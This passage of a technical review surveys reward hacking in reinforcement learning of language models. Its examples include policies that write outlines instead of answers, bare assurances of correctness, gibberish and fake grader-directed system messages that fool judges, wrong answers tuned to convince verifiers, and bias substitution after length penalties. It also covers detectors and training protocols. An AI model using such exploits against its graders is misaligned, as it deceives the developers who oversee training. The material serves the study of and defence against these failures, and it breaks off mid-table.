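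Changing the teacher's instructions led to a different exploit. In another run, the teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, with no mention of maximizing a score. The fine-tuned policy later learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide an example and discuss the effect on performance, and the judge awarded all 30 points. After 896 steps, 42.6% of answers had at least five bullet points that began with instructions like "Discuss" or "Provide". Some of these may have been legitimate advice, but regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

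According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the same problem appeared earlier in *AdvancedIF*, a 2025 paper by He and colleagues on rubric-based training, where models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the verifier. *AdvancedIF* proposed adding criteria to the rubric to prevent this.

### A rule against self-assessment and its possible side effect

Moonshot AI used rules of this kind in training. According to its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Kimi K2 judged its own answers on tasks where correctness is hard to check, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. It compared pairs of answers against several rubrics, and the results became the reward. Two rules meant to prevent reward hacking barred answers from beginning with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why they were good or how they had fulfilled the request. For tasks with detailed instructions,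 the developers added a separate check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed them.

The developers warn that this system may favor confident, assertive answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, and that the model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. They attribute this to rubrics that reward direct, decisive answers and rules that prohibit self-assessment, including disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong".

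One of the printed rubrics supports the first reason because it calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. The rubrics support the second reason less clearly, since neither of the two printed rules mentions hedging. The judge may have applied the ban on explaining why an answer is good to any comment in an answer about the answer itself, or the rules used in training may have been broader than the printed ones.

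The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* gives no measurements to support this warning, such as how often the model hedged before and after training, or how it compares with a model trained without the rules. If the warning is right, a rule meant to stop a policy from praising its own answers can also stop it from admitting doubt. The developers kept updating the judge during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers, which may have improved its assessment of correctness. But those results wouldn't directly teach it when a hedge is appropriate on questions without checkable answers.

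## Training runs: which judge errors a policy finds

*OPD Before RL* showed with its two policies that a policy doesn't always learn to exploit a flaw in its judge. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a policy already does some of the time. If the policy never writes a particular nonsense string, training can't reinforce it, even if the judge would accept that string as correct nine times out of ten.

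The studies below examine which judge errors a policy finds. They record the judges' verdicts or scores, but not the judges' confidence.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a number that a developer can calculate before training. They call it exposure, and it estimates how many rewarded responses a pattern will earn per training step:

exposure = responses per step × rate at which the policy produces the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for the pattern

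The judges compared the policy's final answer to a math problem with a reference answer. In one run, the policy wrote a bare assurance that its answer was correct in 2.1% of responses. The judge accepted this pattern as correct on 61% of 471 problems, which is its false-positive rate. With 256 responses per step, the pattern's exposure, meaning the expected number of responses per step that contain it and are accepted, was about 3.3. Another pattern, which claimed that unnamed theorems proved the answer, had a false-positive rate of 90% but appeared in only 0.6% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the bare assurance first.

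The study used 14 patterns already known to fool judges. They include a lone punctuation mark, random characters, a single word such as "True", a fake system message telling the grader to accept, and the opening phrase of a solution with nothing after it. These are much cruder than length or formatting, and none contains real mathematics.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never writes these patterns on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses matched any of them. Before reinforcement learning, Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated the doses so that every pattern appeared once at each dose. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how easily that pattern fooled the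 judge, since the two might otherwise be correlated.

They then ran GRPO for 300 steps in each of 36 runs, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Twenty-four runs combined four judges with hard and easy problems, and nine tested three further judges on hard problems. The last three used a policy without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers showing it had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

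The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. The table shows how well three measures taken before training predicted which pattern the policy exploited first. The AUROCs show how well each measure separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure | Highest for the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
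| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the pattern | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

In five of the 12 runs, the pattern the policy exploited first ranked first on the product of the two rates but not on either rate alone. The false-positive rate also has a high AUROC, partly because many patterns hardly ever fooled the judge and so were easy to rule out.

Those 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they aren't 12 independent tests. Six further runs give better evidence. Each started from its own version of the policy, with two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of the separate rates predicted different patterns, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

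Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The first exploited pattern in each run had been rewarded a few hundred times before the policy began to exploit it, so a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as long. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern exploited in an earlier run, the policy found another only 10 to 20 steps later than it had found the first.

When training weights verdicts by confidence, the natural extension would be to replace the false-positive rate with the average weight of the judge's verdicts on the pattern. A pattern the judge accepts often but with low confidence would then have lower exposure than one it accepts less often but with near certainty. Nobody seems to have tested this.

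### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs. The two runs in each pair differed only in whether the policy trained on hard or easy problems. Before training, the policy had solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts, and the easy ones in five to seven. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

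The way GRPO calculates its training signal explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, and an accepted answer gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. The mean reward is q, and the standard deviation, with the usual correction for small samples, is √(8q(1 − q)/7). GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so an accepted answer gets a signal of

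(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted answer gets a signal of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and 0.35 if it is one of seven. Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted trick therefore got a signal about 2.6 times as strong on a hard problem as on an easy one.

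Judges also reject tricks some of the time, and those rejections push the policy away from them. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average signal is proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

The average signal is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often (f) than it accepts the group's answers overall (q). For a pattern with f = 0.61, the signal is 0.98 on the hard problems, where q is 0.21, and −0.06 on the easy ones, where q is 0.64. On easy problems, the policy can already earn rewards more reliably by solving them. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average signal by the rate at which the policy produced the pattern, and the product had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure.

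Most of the difference between hard and easy problems comes from subtracting the mean rather than dividing by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives extra weight to both very easy and very hard prompts. Lyu and colleagues calculate that Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, would still give an accepted answer about twice as strong a signal on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different mixes of sources, which might explain part of the effect.

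The same formula explains why the first exploited pattern didn't always last. Once most responses in a group contain that pattern, q approaches the judge's acceptance rate for it, and only a pattern the judge accepts more often can start to replace it. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300, and each time the judge wrongly accepted the replacement more often. Exposure therefore predicts which flaw a policy exploits first, but the false-positive rate may matter more for which flaw it exploits by the end of a long run, as long as the policy keeps producing the alternative.

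### Exploits that nobody planted

Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in three control runs without planted patterns, even though those runs used the judge that was easiest to fool. The policy wrote the patterns so rarely that their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every one. In the main runs, the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern was 1.92. The experiments therefore show which of several planted patterns a policy exploits first, but not that this policy would have discovered them on its own.

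Fine-tuning data can contain such behavior by accident, so planting it isn't entirely artificial. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a small amount of reward hacking in the fine-tuning data was enough to cause severe hacking in later reinforcement learning on a coding task. Lyu and colleagues put that amount at about 1% of the examples.

Policies can also find these flaws when nothing has been planted. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems with GRPO. A rule-based check graded each answer, and a judge regraded the answers that the check rejected. After about 450 steps, the reward suddenly rose, while the policy's score from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character or long stretches of gibberish. Lyu and colleagues' unseeded runs used a smaller policy and stopped at 300 steps, so they might have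 ended too early to show this.

The judge that failed was a model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to verify answers, which raised both its precision and its recall on ordinary responses. The original model also accepted many nonsense answers in tests, but no policy exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find its flaws. Lyu and colleagues' measurements suggest a more specific explanation, because the fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and the original on only 13%. Averaging over many kinds of punctuation hides this difference and makes the two judges look similar.

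Judges that give a verdict without writing out reasoning were much harder to exploit. One such judge, xVerify, accepted almost none of the patterns in either study, and no policy exploited it in training. Newer judges also accept fewer of these patterns. Qwen3.6-35B still accepted the opening brace on 85% of problems, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against it.

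A pattern's starting rate is a poor guide to how soon it becomes common when other parts of the training setup change. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs in which a program, not a judge, gave the reward. One loophole let the policy overwrite the tests that its code had to pass. This earned reward whenever the policy did it correctly, so the policy's exposure to that reward depended only on how often it did so. Yet a policy that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach the point where half of its answers were hacks. The learning rate, the number of answers per prompt and the order of the prompts all affected how long this took.

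The common practice of starting with easy problems made that point come earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this practice leaves the hard problems for late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with the hacks. Their explanation agrees with the calculation above.

### Wrong answers that look right

A policy doesn't need to discover a strange string if its wrong answers already fool the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school math problems by self-play. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format left the model little room to reason, which kept its accuracy low.

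After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the policy's answers to new problems, up from 71.6%, but the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The policy had learned to give wrong answers that the judge was more likely to accept.

Zhou measures the problem as the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy. If A is the accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and M the share of right answers that it rejects, then

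gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M

Before training, A was 0.209, F was 0.651 and M was about 0.036, giving a gap of 0.51. So the judge was already far too lenient, and training widened the gap to 0.74.

Since F can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − A, the share of answers that are wrong, which was 0.79 here. The experiments show how close training gets to this limit. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 84%, which limited the gap to 0.16, and the gap after training was 0.09. Policies therefore have the most room to exploit judge errors on problems they usually get wrong, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which used a different training method.

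Zhou didn't have to plant anything because exposure was already high. Before training, about half of the policy's answers were both wrong and accepted by the judge (0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51). Exposure to Lyu and colleagues' patterns was typically about 1%, even after they were planted.

A control run used the same method and data but rewarded answers for matching the reference. Accuracy rose by three percentage points, and the gap hardly changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

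The policy's new mistakes also fooled judges that had played no part in its training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Lead of right answers over wrong ones, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all agree | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

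The last column is the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its rate for wrong ones. After training, this difference was close to zero for most of these judges. Requiring three judges from different families to agree didn't fix this, and using their agreement as the reward made it worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Once a policy has trained on judges' verdicts, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

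The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. They were still neatly laid out, and the mistakes were in the arithmetic. So a policy can exploit a judge without any of the visible changes described in the previous section, such as longer answers, broader coverage or claims of correctness. A developer who watched only length and formatting could have missed the exploitation, or taken the shorter answers as a good sign. Zhou doesn't identify what made the new mistakes more convincing, so some subtler feature of the wording may have played a part.

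Exploitation can take a different form in another model. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the gap grew in three of five runs. In those three, the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. In the other two, neither the gap nor answer length changed much.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge write down its own answer before it assesses the policy's. The judge can see the policy's answer throughout, but accepts it only if the two match. On 128 problems, this cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2%. The judge had accepted 71.9% when it was only told to solve the problem itself and to reject when in doubt.

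A judge that reaches its own answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. The 71.9% rate is about ten times that limit, and Zhou concludes that the policy's answer was swaying the judge even when the judge was instructed to solve the problem.

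Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than independence. The judge that answered first got 97% of the problems right, while the same model acting as the policy got 20% to 30% right because it couldn't reason at length. The judge must have done much more reasoning on each problem. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved the problems could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored the policy's answers directly could write only 256.

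A stricter version, in which the judge never saw the policy's answer, also prevented exploitation when used as a training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The policy's math accuracy stayed about the same.

For answering first to help, the judge also has to be able to solve the problem. In a coding test, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each task. When an 8-billion-parameter judge didn't answer first, its acceptance rate for the programs it chose was 38 percentage points higher than their true success rate. Answering first reduced this gap to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, answering first increased the gap from 59 to 64 points.

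### Planted biases in open-ended tasks

These results come from small policies and from tasks where a program can check the answer. For essays or advice, there may be no single answer for a judge to write down first, and no clear line between a right response and a false positive. The cues also differ. A policy almost never answers a math problem with a lone brace, but its ordinary responses always vary in length and often in formatting, so it doesn't have to discover these cues. The outcome depends on how much the judge rewards them compared with real quality.

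One way to study this is to plant the bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge score answers against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge looked for one surface feature and added a bonus if it was present:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

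Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions and on tasks with detailed instructions, with one feature per run: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part structure. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, the policy learned the feature, and the reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The exceptions were the warm closing in instruction tasks and the three-part structure in medical answers. Wang and colleagues attribute both to the policy rarely producing those features in those tasks. This is what we would expect if learning a feature depends on how often the policy already produces it, but they don't report those rates at the start of training.

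For the other six, they looked at whether the feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that another answer has it. A value below 1 means the feature is less common in good answers than in the others.

| Task and rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
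| Medical, warm closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Within each task, hacking began later for features that were less common in good answers. This makes sense because a low rubric score offsets part of the bonus. But each combination had only one run, and the pattern is less clear in the runs with other bonus sizes. With a bonus of either 0.3 or 1, the three-part structure had a higher odds ratio than the medical word bias, yet hacking began much later. The policy's ability to produce a feature probably matters too. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the three-part structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The three-part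 structure also spread much more slowly once hacking had begun.

The researchers also trained a policy on each task without any bonus, which shows how much the planted bias hurt performance. On a separate instruction-following test, the unbiased policy scored 33.3, while the policies trained with a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On medical questions, the unbiased policy scored 47.4 and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1, below the untrained model's 42.8. But on Arena-Hard, a general test with an AI judge, the policy that had learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 10.5 and the unbiased one 8.5, so a developer who relied on that test could have chosen the worse policy.

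The second judge's bonus applied to one clearly defined feature and was worth half of the rubric's full scale, which is probably larger than most natural biases in judges. In open-ended training without a planted bias, Mahmoud and colleagues' policies still learned to exploit partial matches with the rubric. But no study here has measured both how often a policy produced a natural cue, such as length or hedging, before training and how much the judge over-rewarded it. Without both numbers, a developer can't calculate exposure for the cues that matter most in open-ended writing.

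## Detecting exploitation, and what happens when one cue is removed

A developer who knows that a reward model favors long answers can subtract a penalty for length. The policy may then learn another way to raise its score, which a developer who only checks length won't notice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls this bias substitution and gives an example from a training run.

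### A length penalty with side effects

They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, using the reward

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The reward model was the Llama-based Skywork model that Fein and colleagues had tested with controlled edits. The team trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8), for 600 steps each. The runs with λ = 0 show what training does without a penalty.

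| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE of stated confidence, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The policies answered 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which has no answer options, and stated the probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. Without the penalty, training left accuracy and stated confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the decline. A developer who tracked only MMLU, which is multiple-choice, would have missed the decline.

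The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mainly because accuracy fell by 15 points. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as overconfidence. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, so the reward model had little length bias to remove. At λ = 4, answers were back to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were close to the noise. The clear harm came at λ = 8, where answers were shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a penalty that is too large than about one that just cancels a bias.

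The proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, so the policy dropped its hedges once length was penalized. The experiment doesn't test this directly. Dropping a hedge also shortens the answer, so the penalty could encourage it even if hedging had no effect on the reward model's scores. Lamparth and colleagues suggest regressing those scores on stated confidence, among answers to the same prompt and with length held fixed. The fall in accuracy needs another explanation. The team thinks more frequent refusals are an unlikely cause, but didn't count them.

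Policies may exploit a different cue in another setup. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that used the same kind of length penalty with PPO and a different reward model. Its policies drifted toward overcautious refusals, roughly the opposite of overconfidence, although the study supported this with examples rather than measurements.

A correlation between two features also doesn't guarantee that a penalty on one will shift the other. Eight models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, the answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. This suggests that a length penalty could encourage flattery, but in the training runs, the policies were not significantly more likely to abandon an answer when a user questioned it.

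### Why a fixed test set can't show where a bias went

Developers often check a correction on a benchmark such as RewardBench, whose answers come from other models. They might find that the corrected scores no longer correlate with length and that the reward model still picks the better answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such fixed data can reliably distinguish the following outcomes, even if the developer knows every answer's true quality.

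| After training on the corrected reward | Other cues stay the same | Another cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The outcome depends on which features occur together in the policy's own answers, and the fixed data doesn't contain those answers. In the usual theory, fully trained policies follow

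new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. Rewarding length therefore also promotes whatever tends to accompany length in the starting model's answers. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the features follow a normal distribution. Removing a weight w from length then changes the average of any other feature by

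−(w / β) × covariance of length and that feature

As an invented example, suppose w/β is 0.5 and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. If the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, with a covariance of −0.4 between length and confidence, removing the reward for length raises average confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. If they are unrelated, average confidence doesn't change. The same formula applies to true quality, which falls if longer answers tend to be better and rises if they tend to be worse. Combining the two confidence outcomes with the two quality outcomes gives the four in the table. The reward model, correction and benchmark are the same in all four cases, so the benchmark scores are too. The proof uses four starting models of this kind.

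The theorem establishes only that such cases exist, so a benchmark can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with how well PPO worked, as scored by other reward models. The proof also requires the benchmark's answers to come from a different source than the starting model. A developer who samples answers from the starting model can measure the covariances directly.

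Benchmarks that only check rankings also don't detect changes in the size of margins. If a correction halves every margin, the rankings stay the same, but a policy trained with PPO behaves as if β had doubled. Standard GRPO avoids this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Confidence weighting is still affected, since under Afzali and colleagues' formula, halving a margin from 2 to 1 lowers a pair's weight from 0.76 to 0.46.

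A second theorem gives the remedy. If the developer trains one policy on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, then measures the average of each cue and the true quality in both policies' answers, the results identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, because those averages define the outcomes. In practice, the difficulty lies in obtaining the measurements:

- The developer needs a list of cues. A clean result only rules out substitution among the cues on the list.
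- The developer needs a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's errors.
- Averages can hide a change. If half the answers become more confident and half become less so, the average may stay the same.

With a finite sample, the developer also has to decide how large a change must be to count as real.

### Re-testing two length corrections

Testing a corrected reward model on a policy's own answers takes little compute with best-of-N selection. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B, then compared the answers that five reward models picked before and after a correction for length. One correction, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores.

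On AlpacaEval, this reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, ignoring its sign, when the calculation pooled answers to all prompts. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and there the correction often made the problem worse:

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After | Length-controlled win rate against the uncorrected model |
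|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% |

After the correction, all four newer models favored shorter answers, probably because some prompts call for long answers and also receive high scores. The fitted curve mixes this difference between prompts with the model's length preference among answers to the same prompt, so subtracting the curve can remove too much. On grade-school math, the correction instead left all five models favoring longer solutions. The accuracy of the selected solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the Allen Institute's model and changed by less than a percentage point for the others.

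The team also tested Fein and colleagues' method of removing the length direction from a reward model's activations. On AlpacaEval, the method won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons when applied to four reward models, but 46.2% when applied to the Allen Institute's.

Most of these differences are small. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop the activation method, and they ran the competing method with default settings. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* itself reported gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate after DPO. The re-tests didn't measure any other cues, so where quality fell, they don't show whether the cause was substitution or overcorrection.

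Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training, and none reported enough evidence to establish a clean success. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, including the two methods in the re-tests. Another 12 reported better answers but did not measure the effect on a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the effect on the policy. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's stated confidence.

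The review doesn't show that most corrections fail, since it judges the evidence each work reported by a standard that came later. But one informative failure came when Bu and colleagues (2025) balanced training pairs by length, a method Singhal and colleagues had also tried. With this correction, too, PPO shortened the policy's answers, from an average of 198 tokens to 125. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, they beat the uncorrected policy's answers 25% of the time and lost 45% of the time.

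### Testing the judge

Controlled edits only test the features that someone has thought to edit, but automated searches can find others. Lamparth and colleagues used the Skywork reward model in their training runs, and they describe an audit of it in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrote answers without changing their length. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored 10 that a strong language-model judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official, and made-up supporting details. The audit didn't test stated confidence, the feature that changed in the training runs. A policy may also never learn some of the biases the audit found.

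**Stress tests.** A developer can combine many such edits into an invariance test, which checks that the judge's score stays the same when the wording or layout changes but the content doesn't. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass, so the developer also needs edits that should lower the score. *RubricRobustness* provides these for judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. It takes answers that a judge has already scored and reverses statements, deletes parts or adds irrelevant text.

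These tests are most useful when run on answers from successive stages of training. Suppose that early in training, restyling an answer changes its score by 0.3 points on average, and reversing its main claim lowers the score by 3 points. If those numbers later become 1.0 and 1.2, the policy has moved toward answers that the judge rates largely on style. Restyling wouldn't expose Zhou's policy, whose neatly presented solutions contained wrong arithmetic. Adding another mistake to those solutions might, because a judge that missed the first mistake may also miss the second.

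Before training, Lyu and colleagues predicted which judge error a policy would exploit first by calculating each error's exposure. They estimated how often the policy produced each pattern from 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number generated in a training run. In four further runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule and recorded, before training, which pattern they expected the policy to exploit next. Exposure predicted the pattern correctly in three of the runs, while the judge's false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. The audit only covers listed patterns, and it describes the starting policy, so it can't reliably predict which pattern will dominate later.

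**The judge's explanations.** Reading a judge's reasons takes little effort, but they may omit the cue that decided the verdict. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. Labels in the prompt dated a text to 1950 or 2025, or attributed it to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts.

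When judging pairs of explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled as newer and 42% when it was labeled as older. Swapping these labels moved Gemini's choices by 16 points. For stories, swapping "human" and "language model" moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 points and Gemini's by 22. Some other shifts were only 3 or 4 points, which means 3 or 4 pairs. The judges cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness in their explanations and never mentioned a label.

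These percentages are net shifts, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out. The labels didn't decide most of the verdicts, and explanations of those verdicts could properly omit the labels. The study recorded verdicts, not confidence, and placed its cues in the prompt rather than in the answers. Still, an explanation that mentions a cue is a useful warning, though the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the cue had no effect.

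### Testing the trained policy

Checking responses against hidden correct answers can reveal a loss of accuracy, whatever cue caused it. The choice of questions matters, as the different results on TriviaQA and MMLU show. The checker can also be wrong. When Lyu and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with a manual review of 200 responses, the two disagreed on five, all of them correct answers that lacked the expected formatting. If a policy stopped using that formatting, it could appear to be exploiting the judge when it wasn't. The method also can't be used for many open-ended tasks, because they have no correct answer to check against.

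If a developer can measure the true objective, software can monitor whether the reward diverges from it. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) introduces six detectors for games, simulated robots and simple navigation tasks. One raises an alarm if the correlation between the reward and the true objective falls more than 0.5 below its early level. On expert-labeled episodes, the detectors together found 82% of the hacking, and 22% of their alarms were false. They may work less well on language models. The correlation can also fall for a harmless reason, such as when a policy's answers have all become good and vary little in quality.

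A second judge can assess open-ended answers, but it may share the training judge's errors. It may also use the same flawed rubric, so Mahmoud and colleagues had their stronger judges assess answers without one as well. They also propose a signal that needs no judge, based on the probabilities the policy assigns to text. The signal followed the stronger judges' assessments and detected when a policy trained with a weak judge had stopped improving.

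Tracking several features during training is the only one of these methods aimed directly at substitution. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy, and also suggest formatting and hedging. A developer should compare the results with those from a policy trained without the correction. A change in a feature doesn't by itself show harm, since a more accurate policy may appropriately hedge less. The method also misses errors that leave every tracked feature unchanged.

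### A protocol for confidence-weighted training

Confidence weighting needs extra checks, because a cue can affect how much a verdict counts without changing the verdict. Nobody seems to have tested the following procedure as a whole.

The developer starts by sampling several answers per prompt from the starting policy, on questions with known answers. The judge compares pairs in which one answer is right and the other is wrong, in both orders, and the developer averages the two margins. A regression then estimates

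margin for the right answer = a + b₁ × length gap + b₂ × formatting gap + b₃ × hedging gap

where each gap is the right answer's value minus the wrong answer's. Here a is the margin from correctness when the cues are equal, and each b measures how much a cue moves the judge's confidence with correctness held fixed. The pairs should include the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, because keeping only one kind would distort the estimates.

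Right answers can also differ in clarity or completeness, which may correlate with formatting. Editing the formatting of a few hundred answers and rescoring them checks b₂. Doing the same on open-ended prompts tests whether the estimates apply when there is no correct answer.

The developer then trains policies with equal weights, the judge's weights, shuffled weights, and weights with the estimated effect of the cues removed. At regular intervals, the developer repeats the regression on each policy's new answers, since the judge may respond differently to them. The developer uses the same pairs to check how accurate the judge's most confident verdicts still are and whether wrong verdicts now carry more weight on average than correct ones. If they do, weighting amplifies the judge's errors. The developer compares these results with those from the equal-weight run, because a policy's remaining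 mistakes may become harder to spot as it improves.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer uses confidence-weighted DPO and finds these average margins on the starting policy's answers. The last column is the weight that Afzali and colleagues' formula gives a pair with that margin.

| Which answer has headings | Margin for the right answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right one | 2.0 | 0.76 |
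| Both or neither | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| Only the wrong one | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Correctness contributes 1.2 to the margin and headings contribute 0.8. A typical pair in which the right answer has the headings therefore counts almost four times as much as one in which the wrong answer has them. The regression also finds that leaving out hedges contributes 0.3. The developer removes the effect of headings from the weights but ignores the smaller effect of hedging. (If removing it makes the margin favor the other answer, the developer drops the pair.) Training produces these results:

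| | Starting policy | Equal weights | Shuffled weights | Judge's weights | Headings' effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
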